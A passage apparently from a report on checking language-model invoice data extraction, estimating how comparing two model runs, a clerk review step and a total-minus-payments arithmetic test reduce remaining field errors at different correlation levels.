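By the earlier formulas, the second version reveals 96 of the 200 errors and repeats the other 104. It also introduces 96 errors where the draft was right. Always using the new value would gain nothing, so the fourth step is needed. Of the 192 fields that differ, that step settles 144 correctly and about 10 wrongly, and sends 38 to the clerk. About 114 errors remain.

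The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Fields that differ | Fields for the clerk | Errors left | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 307 | 61 | 62 | 2,307 |
| 0.5 | 192 | 38 | 114 | 2,192 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 15 | 165 | 2,077 |

For comparison, a yes/no check with the error rates MacDonald and colleagues measured would send 271 fields to the clerk and leave 174 errors. A stronger checker could do much better, so the company should test this option in its pilot too.

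Most of the remaining errors appear in both versions, so making the second version more independent matters more than improving the fourth step. Running the same prompt again may not be enough. When Brinkmann and Bizer ran GPT-4o three times with the fields in a different order, the values hardly changed, and a majority vote didn't significantly improve the results. Using a different model for the second version would probably help more.

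A simple calculation can catch some of the errors that the second call repeats. That call's output already includes the total and any payments, so the program can test whether the total minus the payments equals the amount to pay. If half of the 104 repeated errors fail this test, the clerk receives 52 more fields and the errors left fall from 114 to about 62. On our invoice, the test would catch the mistake even if both versions gave 1,440.00 as the amount to pay, because the total of 1,440.00 minus the deposit of 200.00 is 1,240.00.
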